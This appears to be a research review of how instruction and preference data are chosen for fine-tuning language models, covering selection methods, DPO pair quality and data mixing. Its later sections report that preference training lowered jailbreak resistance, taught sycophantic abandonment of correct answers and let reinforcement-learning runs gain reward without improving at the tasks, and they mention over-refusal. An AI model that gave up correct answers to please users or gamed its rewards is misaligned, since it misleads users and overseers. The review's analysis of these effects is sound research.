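RDS+ turns these similarities into a dataset by round-robin. Each target example in turn gets its closest remaining match from the pool, until the budget is full. Suppose the target examples are an algebra problem and a letter of condolence, and the pool is full of algebra. Taking the highest similarities overall could fill the whole budget with algebra. Round-robin selection gives each target example an equal share, so the dataset covers the letter too, even if good matches for it are scarce.

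The same procedure works across tasks. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged each candidate's scores over all their tasks, the final model's average performance fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Candidates were generally more similar to the maths problems than to open-ended requests, so the maths problems had too much influence on the averaged scores.

### What happened when the pool grew

Ivison and colleagues wanted to know whether selection methods still work with pools of the size that developers really use. They gathered the sources behind Tulu 2, an open family of fine-tuned models, without the downsampling that its developers had applied. This gave them 5.8 million examples, about 70% of them from a single source. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, both from the full pool and from a random 200,000 of it, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B for each test. The tests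 covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, multilingual questions, code, reading comprehension and open-ended requests. This table gives the average scores:

| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in the pool's proportions | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Difficulty score (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
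| Embedding model GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Embedding model NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run (too costly) |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A bigger pool contains more good examples, but selecting the same number from it means relying on more extreme scores. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of the small pool and the top 0.2% of the large one. If a score is only loosely related to usefulness, the highest-scoring examples may be mostly oddities. That would explain why the perplexity and difficulty methods got worse.

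Testing only on AlpacaEval would have made the difficulty score look better than it was. With the small pool, it had the highest AlpacaEval result of any method, 45.9, compared with 42.3 for RDS+ and 18.4 for random sampling in the pool's proportions. It favoured conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, which suit AlpacaEval's judge. On reading comprehension, it reached 57.9, compared with 83.5 for the same random sample.

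About 85% of RDS+'s total gain between the small pool and the large one also came from just two tests. Its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 on maths problems and from 42.3 to 53.5 on AlpacaEval, while its scores for knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension hardly changed. Each RDS+ result comes from a single training run, while the random results are averages of three.

RDS+, LESS and the embedding methods had another advantage because they used between 8 and 500 examples similar to each test's questions. Random sampling, perplexity and the difficulty score had no information about the target. The table therefore partly measures the value of having that information in advance.

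### One dataset for many tasks

Most developers want a single model that does many things. Ivison and colleagues next chose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests, matching the size of the Tulu 2 developers' hand-chosen mixture. RDS+ averaged 50.9, the hand-chosen mixture 49.5, balanced random sampling 47.5, and sampling in the pool's proportions 44.5. Every automatic method except RDS+ and one of the embedding models scored below balanced random sampling.

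Balancing the sources takes no extra compute and gained 3 points here, nearly as much as RDS+ gained on top of it. Balancing gained almost nothing when the team repeated the experiment with the newer Tulu 3 data and Llama 3.1 8B. There the team chose 939,000 examples, and RDS+ scored 76.1, balanced random sampling 74.7, unbalanced random sampling 74.6 and the official Tulu 3 mixture 73.3. A random sample is hard to beat when the budget is about a fifth of the pool and experts have already picked the pool's sources.

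### Counting the cost of selection

These comparisons give each method the same number of training examples and ignore the work of choosing them. Ivison and colleagues estimated that work too. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token, and reading a token without training takes about 2N. RDS+ has to read all P examples in the pool, while training uses only the D chosen ones. By the team's formulas, which assume two passes of training, the ratio is:

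$$\frac{\text{cost of selection}}{\text{cost of training}}=\frac{P}{3D}$$

Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million therefore takes about 190 times as much compute as training on them. Measured times are consistent with this. Processing the 4.8 million examples in the Tulu 3 pool took 87 GPU-hours, and training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour on one GPU. The ratio drops to about six when 326,000 examples are selected. A developer could instead use the compute for selecting and training on those 326,000 to train on roughly 2.3 million random examples.

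With the compute for selection included, RDS+ began to beat balanced random sampling only at about 326,000 examples, or 6% of the pool, and was clearly better above that. A model trained on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ matched one trained on the entire pool, and with more than a million examples it did better. Most papers on data selection test selecting around 10,000 examples, where the training compute saved is tiny compared with the compute needed to score a large pool.

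### Separating the representation from the selection rule

Earlier studies disagree about whether selecting examples by hidden-state similarity beats random sampling. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, selection using only the last token's state did worse than random sampling on all three benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues also tried a last-token version, which averaged 45.4, a point below RDS+ but above random sampling. The way of averaging the states therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. The two teams also used different data pools and different rules for picking examples based on the similarities.

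Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, varied these parts one at a time. They combined three representations (LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and a separate embedding model) with several selection rules. Their main experiments used about 198,000 Tulu 2 examples, five target tasks, budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples and three training runs for each setting.

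To test the representations, they sorted the pool into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance. With the other two representations, the loss showed little relation to distance, and in some cases the farthest group gave the lowest loss. By this measure, gradients were the only representation for which closer examples were reliably more useful.

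Lower loss did not always mean better answers, however. Among models trained on the closest group, the one that used the embedding model beat the one that used LESS on four of the five tasks, despite its higher loss. Across budgets, LESS with the round-robin did best on three tasks and RDS+ on maths problems. On code, random sampling was competitive at larger budgets.

The selection rule also mattered. LESS's original rule, which takes the candidates with the highest similarity to any target example, consistently did worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. It may have picked examples that resembled only some of the targets. The round-robin tended to do best with small budgets. With larger budgets, the better rules were based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement, and chose candidates that match the targets as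 a group.

Even these patterns depended on the data pool. When the examples came from Dolci Instruct (the newer data behind Olmo 3), RDS+ and the embedding model often matched or beat LESS on reasoning, code and mathematics, and no selection rule was consistently best. In one case, the base version of a recent 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on a hard version of MMLU than the fine-tuned versions. Studies that don't compare against the base model can mistake the least harmful selection for a helpful one.

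Across the experiments, the advantage over random sampling usually shrank as the budget grew. Some shrinkage is inevitable, since two methods that both take the entire pool must end up with the same data. Nayak and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the advantage under simplifying assumptions. One term in it shrinks with the budget B as:

$$B^{-1/d}$$

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. With the 8,192 dimensions that LESS uses, this term falls by less than 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples. It can't account for the narrowing that the team observed unless the data really varies in far fewer dimensions, which they consider possible.

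Several recent selectors reportedly improve results with small subsets, and those of Jiang and colleagues and of Han and Huang beat full datasets. But beating the full dataset is weak evidence for a selection rule, because random subsets sometimes do so too. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B scored 54.5 on a set of reasoning tasks after training on a random 5% of the pool and 53.0 after training on all of it. The selected subset is better compared with several random subsets of the same size.

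### When selection pays

Selection is most likely to help when the pool is large and uneven and the developer has good examples of the target. Poor target examples can do serious harm. Ivison and colleagues tried using Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, as the target examples instead of examples like the test questions. On the Tulu 2 pool this worked almost as well as the original method, with an average of 50.4. On the Tulu 3 pool it lowered the average to 67.3, more than 7 points below random sampling. The selected data improved chat performance, which the target examples covered, but hurt much else. The AlpacaEval score rose to 84.5, while the score on multilingual questions fell to 49.4, compared with 68.8 for balanced random sampling.

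Selection also becomes more worthwhile if a developer can reuse the scores or compute them with a smaller model. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, data selected with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 61.9 across eight models of similar or larger size, compared with 63.0 for data selected with Llama 2 7B. Nayak and colleagues got useful gradients from models with only 135 million parameters, although selection with another small model did no better than random sampling on several tasks. For a single training run on a few thousand examples from a huge pool, a random sample balanced across sources is the sensible default, and a method that needs more compute should have to outperform it.

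This advice applies to capability and helpfulness, which are nearly all that these studies tested. The QDIT experiments used a reward model trained partly on judgments of harmlessness, but they used it to grade answers to general instructions. Ivison and colleagues say they did not analyse safety.

The omission could affect the results. About 12% of the official Tulu 3 mixture comes from three collections that deal with refusals and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The same collections make up about 6% of the unfiltered pool. None of the seven tests measures the behaviour these collections teach, so some of random sampling's lead over the official mixture may come from having less safety data. A rule that selects examples similar to maths problems and reading-comprehension questions isn't designed to keep safety data either.

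Developers could use the same methods to select data for training safe conduct, with examples of that conduct as the target. Xia and colleagues suggest replacing LESS's loss with a measure of harmfulness. The selection would then depend heavily on which dangers the developer had thought to include.

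## What makes a preference pair useful

In supervised fine-tuning, the model can only imitate the response it is given. A preference pair contains a chosen response and a rejected one, so the model can also learn from the difference between them. Developers have to decide whether to focus on improving the chosen responses or on making the contrast with the rejected ones clearer.

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite advice, although both used DPO on the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned this 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on instructions but not yet on preferences. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues concluded in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the quality gap between the responses can be enough, even when both are weak.

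### The model that minimises the DPO loss

Take one prompt and two possible responses, a and b. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution π_l. Pairs with a chosen and b rejected then appear in proportion to π_w(a)π_l(b), and pairs the other way round in proportion to π_w(b)π_l(a). The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring a matches the share of pairs in which a is chosen. In terms of odds, this means:

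$$e^{\beta(h(a)-h(b))}=\frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}$$

As before, h is the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. The equation holds for every two responses at once if βh(y) equals the logarithm of π_w(y)/π_l(y) plus a constant. Solving for the trained model gives the result that Pan and colleagues proved:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

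Suppose a maths problem has only three possible responses, and β is 1:

| Response | Starting model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 30% | 10% | 3.00 | 75% |
| Partly correct | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 20% |
| Wrong | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 5% |

Each value in the last column is the starting probability times the ratio (1.5, 0.4 and 0.1), divided by the sum of these products, 2. Here the chosen responses are correct less often than the starting model's own, so supervised fine-tuning on them would lower the model's accuracy towards 30%. DPO raises it to 75% because correct responses are three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones.

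If the rejected responses instead come from the starting model, the rejected column becomes 50%, 30% and 20%. The reference model's probabilities then cancel, and the trained model exactly copies the chosen distribution, with 30% correct. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and they think it unreasonable to expect a model to do much better than the responses it learns from. Their formula allows this, though, if the rejected responses are bad enough in the right way.

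The formula describes the result of unlimited training on unlimited data. Developers commonly set β between 0.03 and 0.1. A β of 0.1 would raise the ratios to the tenth power, and the model in the table would then give the correct response more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops far short of that. The independence assumption also fits responses from two fixed models better than it fits pairs that a judge has sorted into better and worse.

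### Evidence for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained on different combinations of these responses, averaging three runs for each. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
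|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst one, but changing the rejected response moved the score by only 2.9 points when the chosen response was always the best one. The paper describes no steady trend when the rejected response changes, but in the UltraFeedback results, scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and a test of precise instruction following all improved at every step as the rejected response got worse.

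Improving the chosen response while keeping the worst one as the rejected response also widens the gap between the two, so the 10.7-point gain combines two effects. Further datasets separated them. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap was wide and from 21.3 to 28.4 when it was narrow. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected responses added just 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

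### Evidence for the gap

Geng and colleagues began with a toy example that measured "quality" by the number of bold section headings in a response. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81.1 when the preferred response in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, DPO hardly changed the number.

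Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data behind Tülu 3. To make the original data, many strong models responded to about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of roughly $10,000. The replacement used the same prompts, but every chosen response came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with no judge checking the pairs. When GPT-4o rated samples of the chosen responses out of 5, the original data averaged 4.44 and the replacement 3.98.

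The starting model averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks. Training on the cheap pairs raised this to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with cheap pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses scored 57.5 overall, about the same as the starting model, but on competition mathematics it scored 63.1 and the starting model scored 31.2. It beat the starting model on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the total gain from training. Some of that gain may therefore be ordinary learning from a model with better answers.

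That can't be the whole explanation. On instruction following, the Qwen model scored 64.0, below the starting model's 71.3, yet training on the pairs raised the starting model to 78.6. The result was similar on GSM8K with two Llama models. The larger one scored 75.7, and the starting model rose from 76.0 to 81.5 after training on the pairs.

### How wide the gap needs to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which allow 21 combinations of a larger model and a smaller one. Geng and colleagues trained on preference pairs from all 21 and had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale to estimate the quality gap between the two models in each combination. Benchmark performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

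The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, up to a point. Pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models had a large gap but raised the average only to 59.3, probably because the chosen responses came from a model far weaker than the one being trained. Once the model behind the chosen responses was about as good as the starting model, using a stronger one brought little further improvement, even though the comparison favoured stronger models. It used each model's best result when paired with any smaller model, and the 72-billion-parameter model had six smaller models to pair with, while the 3-billion-parameter model had only two.

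Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with those from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion one made the starting model worse. The chosen responses were among the best available and, on average, better than the rejected ones. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the starting model can produce, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

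These failures are evidence against simple versions of both theories. The formula for the ideal DPO model doesn't account for them either, because it predicts a small improvement from any small gap that favours correct answers. The damage must come from how training proceeds with finite data and shared weights.

### Why two weak teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues proved that learning from weak pairs is possible in logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. In their setup, each model is a list of weights θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the correct weights θ*. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an angle of 36°, 70% to 54° and 60% to 72°.

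Suppose the student is 80% accurate and learns to prefer the labels of a 70% teacher, θ_c, over those of a 60% teacher, θ_r. The average training step moves the student in this direction:

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of v that points towards θ* is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28. It is positive because one teacher is better than the other, and it does not depend on the student's accuracy. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to the student's own, so they do little harm at first. The paper calculates that, at these accuracies and with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student.

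But the improvement in this example is tiny. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student peaks at about 80.2%. If training continued past that point, the teachers' errors would build up and the student would eventually fall towards 57%, below both teachers. The proof explains why weak pairs can point in a useful direction and why it matters when training stops, but it does not account for a six-point gain in a language model. Real models also learn from much of the same text, so their errors are not random. An error common to both teachers cancels out, but an error that the student shares with only the better teacher grows stronger.

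### Responses that appear in no pair

The toy example with headings is also relevant to a theorem by Pan and colleagues, which states that a DPO training step does not change the probability of a response that appears in none of the pairs. They conclude that a preference dataset must include excellent responses for the model to learn to produce them.

The proof assumes that each response has its own setting, which training can adjust without affecting any other. But a language model uses the same weights to produce every response, so a change that makes one response with headings more likely also affects others. In the toy example, no training response had more than three headings, yet the trained model wrote 81. When the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall, as they did with the harmful Qwen pairs, other responses must become more likely.

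Even with separate settings, the theorem would not fully hold, because probabilities have to add up to 1. If a common chosen response gains more probability than a rare rejected one loses, the total probability of all other responses has to fall.

The DPO loss has no term that directly rewards a response missing from the preference pairs, so any improvement in such responses depends on how the model generalises. Generalisation apparently helped with the weak Qwen pairs, but it can also lead the model to produce a page of headings. Including good examples is the more dependable way to get a particular kind of response.

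### How far the two findings agree

The two teams' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both sets of experiments, very weak chosen responses gave smaller gains, and widening an already large gap added little. When Pan and colleagues held the chosen responses fixed, the narrowest gap averaged 1.34 points on their reward model's scale. That may already be past the point where Geng and colleagues saw gains level off, but nobody has converted one scale to the other.

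Pan and colleagues disagree with Geng and colleagues about whether it helps to use chosen responses much better than the model's own, partly because of their choice of benchmarks. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval, where the best chosen responses were far above the starting model's level. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 35.8, while MMLU fell slightly. Geng and colleagues report an average over 11 benchmarks, in which a 10.7-point rise on AlpacaEval adds only about one point, so a benefit that appears mostly in chat evaluations could easily look like a plateau.

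The teams also built their pairs differently. Pan and colleagues picked the best of five responses for each prompt, so the model that supplied the chosen response could vary by prompt. Geng and colleagues used one model's responses throughout, good and bad. Picking the best of five can find an unusually good answer from a mediocre model, but it can also favour the reward model's biases.

Even a high AlpacaEval score did not require expensive responses. The cheap Qwen pairs brought the starting model to 36.1, close to the 36.5 from Pan and colleagues' best responses. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the teams trained on different prompts and generated their test answers with different settings.

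For a model of this size, chosen responses should probably be at least about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. Improving them further is most likely to improve the style and helpfulness that chat judges reward. Testing this properly would require scoring both teams' pairs on one scale and running the trained models on the same benchmarks.

### How Olmo 3 used the gap

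Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model that writes out long chains of thought, and few open models were available to supply varied responses of this kind. Its developers therefore relied on the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Further supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 made their model worse, but pairing those same responses with rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version gave it a useful contrast to learn from.

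Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 such pairs. They filtered the chosen responses for unwanted topics and for passages in which the model identified itself as another system. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because mistakes in those responses could make the contrast more useful. They also tuned the amount of data, having found that stopping early was important for good results.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of thought, more models were available. Its preference data consists of 125,000 pairs from the large and small Qwen models, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). Ettinger and colleagues report that the Qwen pairs and the pairs GPT-4.1 selected each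 added gains that the other did not.

### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

DPO has no way to tell which difference between two responses made one of them better. If the stronger model also writes longer answers or uses more headings, the ratio in the formula grows for those features as well. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single feature f would predict which response is the chosen one:

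$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_f(\text{chosen model})-p_f(\text{rejected model})\big|$$

Here p_f is the share of a model's responses that have the feature. If one model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, a model in training could rank 75% of the pairs correctly by looking only for headings. More data from the same two models would not help, since every batch would have the same imbalance. Headings can also predict the preferred response within each subject even when the overall rates match, as may happen if the stronger model uses more headings in maths and fewer in code.

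In one set of experiments, preference pairs from two fixed models did much worse than judged pairs from many models. OLMo-2-1B-SFT averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before preference training. Training on the original judged data raised this by 4.80 points, while training on data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet during training the models got better at ranking the fixed pairs than the judged ones, which suggests that they had learned to use a cue that was easier to pick up than quality.

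Length often identified the chosen response, which was longer in 82% of the pairs from the 4- and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, compared with 55% in the judged data. For some OLMo pairs, length barely helped to identify the chosen response, but formatting did. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier using only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, separated the chosen from the rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models and quite well for another. Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and retrain, so they have not shown directly that formatting caused the poor results.

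They did test a related prediction, that drawing responses from more models should weaken the clues. They ranked nine models by benchmark performance, grouped them into three tiers, and always chose the response from the higher tier, without using a judge. For three of the four models they trained, the average gain was larger than with fixed pairs. For example, Gemma 2 2B gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. These gains were still well below those from judged data.

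It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues matched the performance of judged data using a single pair of models while Curci and colleagues fell so far short. Length may be one reason. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777), so the model could not do well just by writing more. Their labels were also fairly accurate, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them. The two teams also trained different models and used different generations of Qwen.

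Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose measuring how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_w-r_l)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

A pair's score is a fraction whose numerator grows with the difference between the two reward-model scores, r_w and r_l. The denominator contains e, the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p, the difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives them. If two pairs have the same difference in reward, the pair with more similar responses scores higher.

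Across the trained models, improvement on AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.59 with the average DCRM of the training data and 0.43 with the reward difference alone. Choosing pairs by DCRM from existing responses also improved results. The method can do no better than its reward model, which may favour length or formatting.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Responses sampled from the model being trained tend to resemble one another, so pairs of them have fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. Huang and Goyal compared these on-policy pairs with off-policy pairs, whose responses come from other models. To build a pair from a single model, they sampled five responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They also built pairs with one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after DPO.

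| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The model's own responses | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma only | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral only | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

On-policy pairs were clearly best for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.2, where Gemma's responses did slightly better. Single-source pairs also had an advantage over mixed pairs because they had five candidates per prompt, while each mixed pair had only one response from each model. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because they use the same responses. Letting the reward model pick the preferred response in each pair worked much better than always preferring the stronger model's response, which left Llama 3.2 worse than before training. Model outputs after training also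 reflected stylistic differences between the two sources, such as Gemma's heavier use of emojis.

Pan and colleagues analysed training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones. When β is small, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If every sample from a model gets the same weight, the updates that would lower the samples' probabilities cancel out on average, leaving only the push towards the chosen responses.

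The experiments support the claim that, in this setting, the chosen responses largely determine what the model can learn. On UltraFeedback, the online version scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8, with similar results on the other benchmarks.

The chosen responses can also come from the model being trained. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain from preference training is small, but it came without any chosen response better than what the model could already write.

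Many developers mix a little on-policy data into an existing dataset. Pan and colleagues did this for 10% or 20% of their prompts. For each of these prompts, they generated eight responses with the starting model and used a reward model to compare the best one with the original chosen response. They used the better of the two as the new chosen response and the other as the new rejected response, discarding the original rejected response.

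When the chosen responses were high quality, replacing 10% of the pairs with on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4. When they were low quality, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% brought no further benefit in either case. The smaller gain may be overstated, because the average quality listed for the low-quality data matches the medium tier, which scored 26.7 without on-policy data, rather than the low tier, which scored 25.8.

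The benefit varied across tests. With good chosen responses, GSM8K accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. The procedure also changes the quality of the responses as well as their source. The chosen response's reward-model score can only stay the same or rise, and the rejected response usually improves too. The experiment therefore supports adding a small amount of on-policy data to a good dataset, but it does not show that the on-policy source alone caused the gain.

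### Unwanted habits that pass through the pairs

Preference training can raise a model's average score on skill benchmarks while making it worse in ways they don't measure, such as resistance to jailbreaks. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the starting model averaged 90.1 on three tests of jailbreak resistance. Training on the best cheap pairs lowered this average to 74.7, and training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The models refused openly unsafe requests about as often as before.

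The larger Qwen model used to make the preference pairs was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. This only partly explains the drop in jailbreak resistance, because pairs from two Llama models, the larger of which was harder to jailbreak, also lowered resistance, to 82.0. The team suspects that the prompts, which were the same in all these datasets, produced too few useful contrasts about safety.

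Blank and colleagues found a similar problem with sycophantic agreement, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not reduce this.

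The Qwen pairs caused most of the increase. The larger Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on pairs from different combinations of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

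Nobody could have found this habit by reading the pairs. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in none did the model abandon a correct answer. According to a judge model, the chosen responses agreed with the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an automated method linked most closely to the habit had little effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two sources seems to cause much of the habit.

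Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, which in practice could mean having a judge select from many models' responses. They also compared two datasets on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Training on the original judged data slightly lowered the model's rate of sycophantic agreement, but keeping the same prompts and taking all the responses from the large and small Qwen models more than doubled it.

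## Setting the shares of skills and safety data

A developer who has collected good examples of mathematics, code, chat and safe conduct still has to decide how much of each to use. Training runs are limited in size, so using more of one kind of data means using less of another. Researchers have developed methods for optimising these shares, but the gains over equal shares are often small. Too little safety data leaves a model easy to misuse, while too much makes it refuse harmless requests.

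### Weights, source sizes and repetition

A mixture gives each source i a weight w_i, its share of the training tokens, and the weights add up to 1. If training runs for N tokens and the source contains S_i tokens, the model sees each of the source's examples this many times on average:

$$r_i=\frac{w_i N}{S_i}$$

Suppose a developer trains on 100 million tokens from three sources:

| Source | Size in tokens | Weight by size | Times seen | Adjusted weight | Times seen |
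|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60 million | 60% | 1 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Chat | 38 million | 38% | 1 | 40% | 1.05 |
| Safety | 2 million | 2% | 1 | 20% | 10 |

With the adjusted weights, the model trains on each safety example ten times and on only two thirds of the maths data. With a second epoch, or pass through the same mixed data, it would train on each safety example 20 times. It may then memorise particular answers, so writing new safety examples is a better way to raise the weight of the safety data.

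A dataset's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of examples. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) used a filtered copy of the instruction data for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's 2024 model family. Safety data made up 4.65% of the tokens but about 15% of the examples, based on the average lengths that the paper's figures imply.

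### How sources help and hinder each other

All the sources train the same network, so training on one changes how the model handles the others. When Li and colleagues increased the amount of general instruction data for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's perplexity fell on maths and code as well. Maths and code problems are also written as instructions, so training the model to follow instructions helps with them.

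In a related experiment, a training set of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions gave 76.8% accuracy on a medical test, while an equally large set of only medical questions gave 76.4%. The difference is too small to show that the general data helped, but replacing two-thirds of the medical data with it evidently did not reduce accuracy.

Training on one skill can also damage others. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that training only on precise instructions, such as a required word count, improved that skill but lowered the AlpacaEval score. Training on a mixture of tasks improved precise instruction following about as much and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The mixed run earned lower rewards in training than the single-skill runs, which the team takes as a sign that it learned fewer ways to raise its reward without doing the tasks better.

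The best shares also depend on the size of the dataset, because skills need different amounts of data. In the 2023 experiments by Dong and colleagues, chat ability improved only slowly after about 1,000 examples, while mathematical ability kept growing. A mixture that suits a small dataset may therefore waste examples in a large one.

### Searching with small models

Developers can set weights by hand, training with and without each source and comparing the results. This requires too many training runs when there are many sources, so several methods search with small proxy models and apply the resulting weights to a larger one. *FastMix* (2026) describes the best-known methods. DoReMi trains one small model and adjusts the weights according to its relative losses on the sources. RegMix trains hundreds of small models on different mixtures and uses the results to predict the best mixture.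 CLIMB needs fewer models because it repeatedly narrows the search to the most promising mixtures. Such a search can take hundreds of GPU-hours, but *FastMix* reports reducing this to about one GPU-hour.

The data shares that suit a small model may not suit a large one. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge data grew with model size while the shares of maths and code shrank. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small proxy runs become inaccurate for maths and code, because the models don't train long enough to learn these skills.

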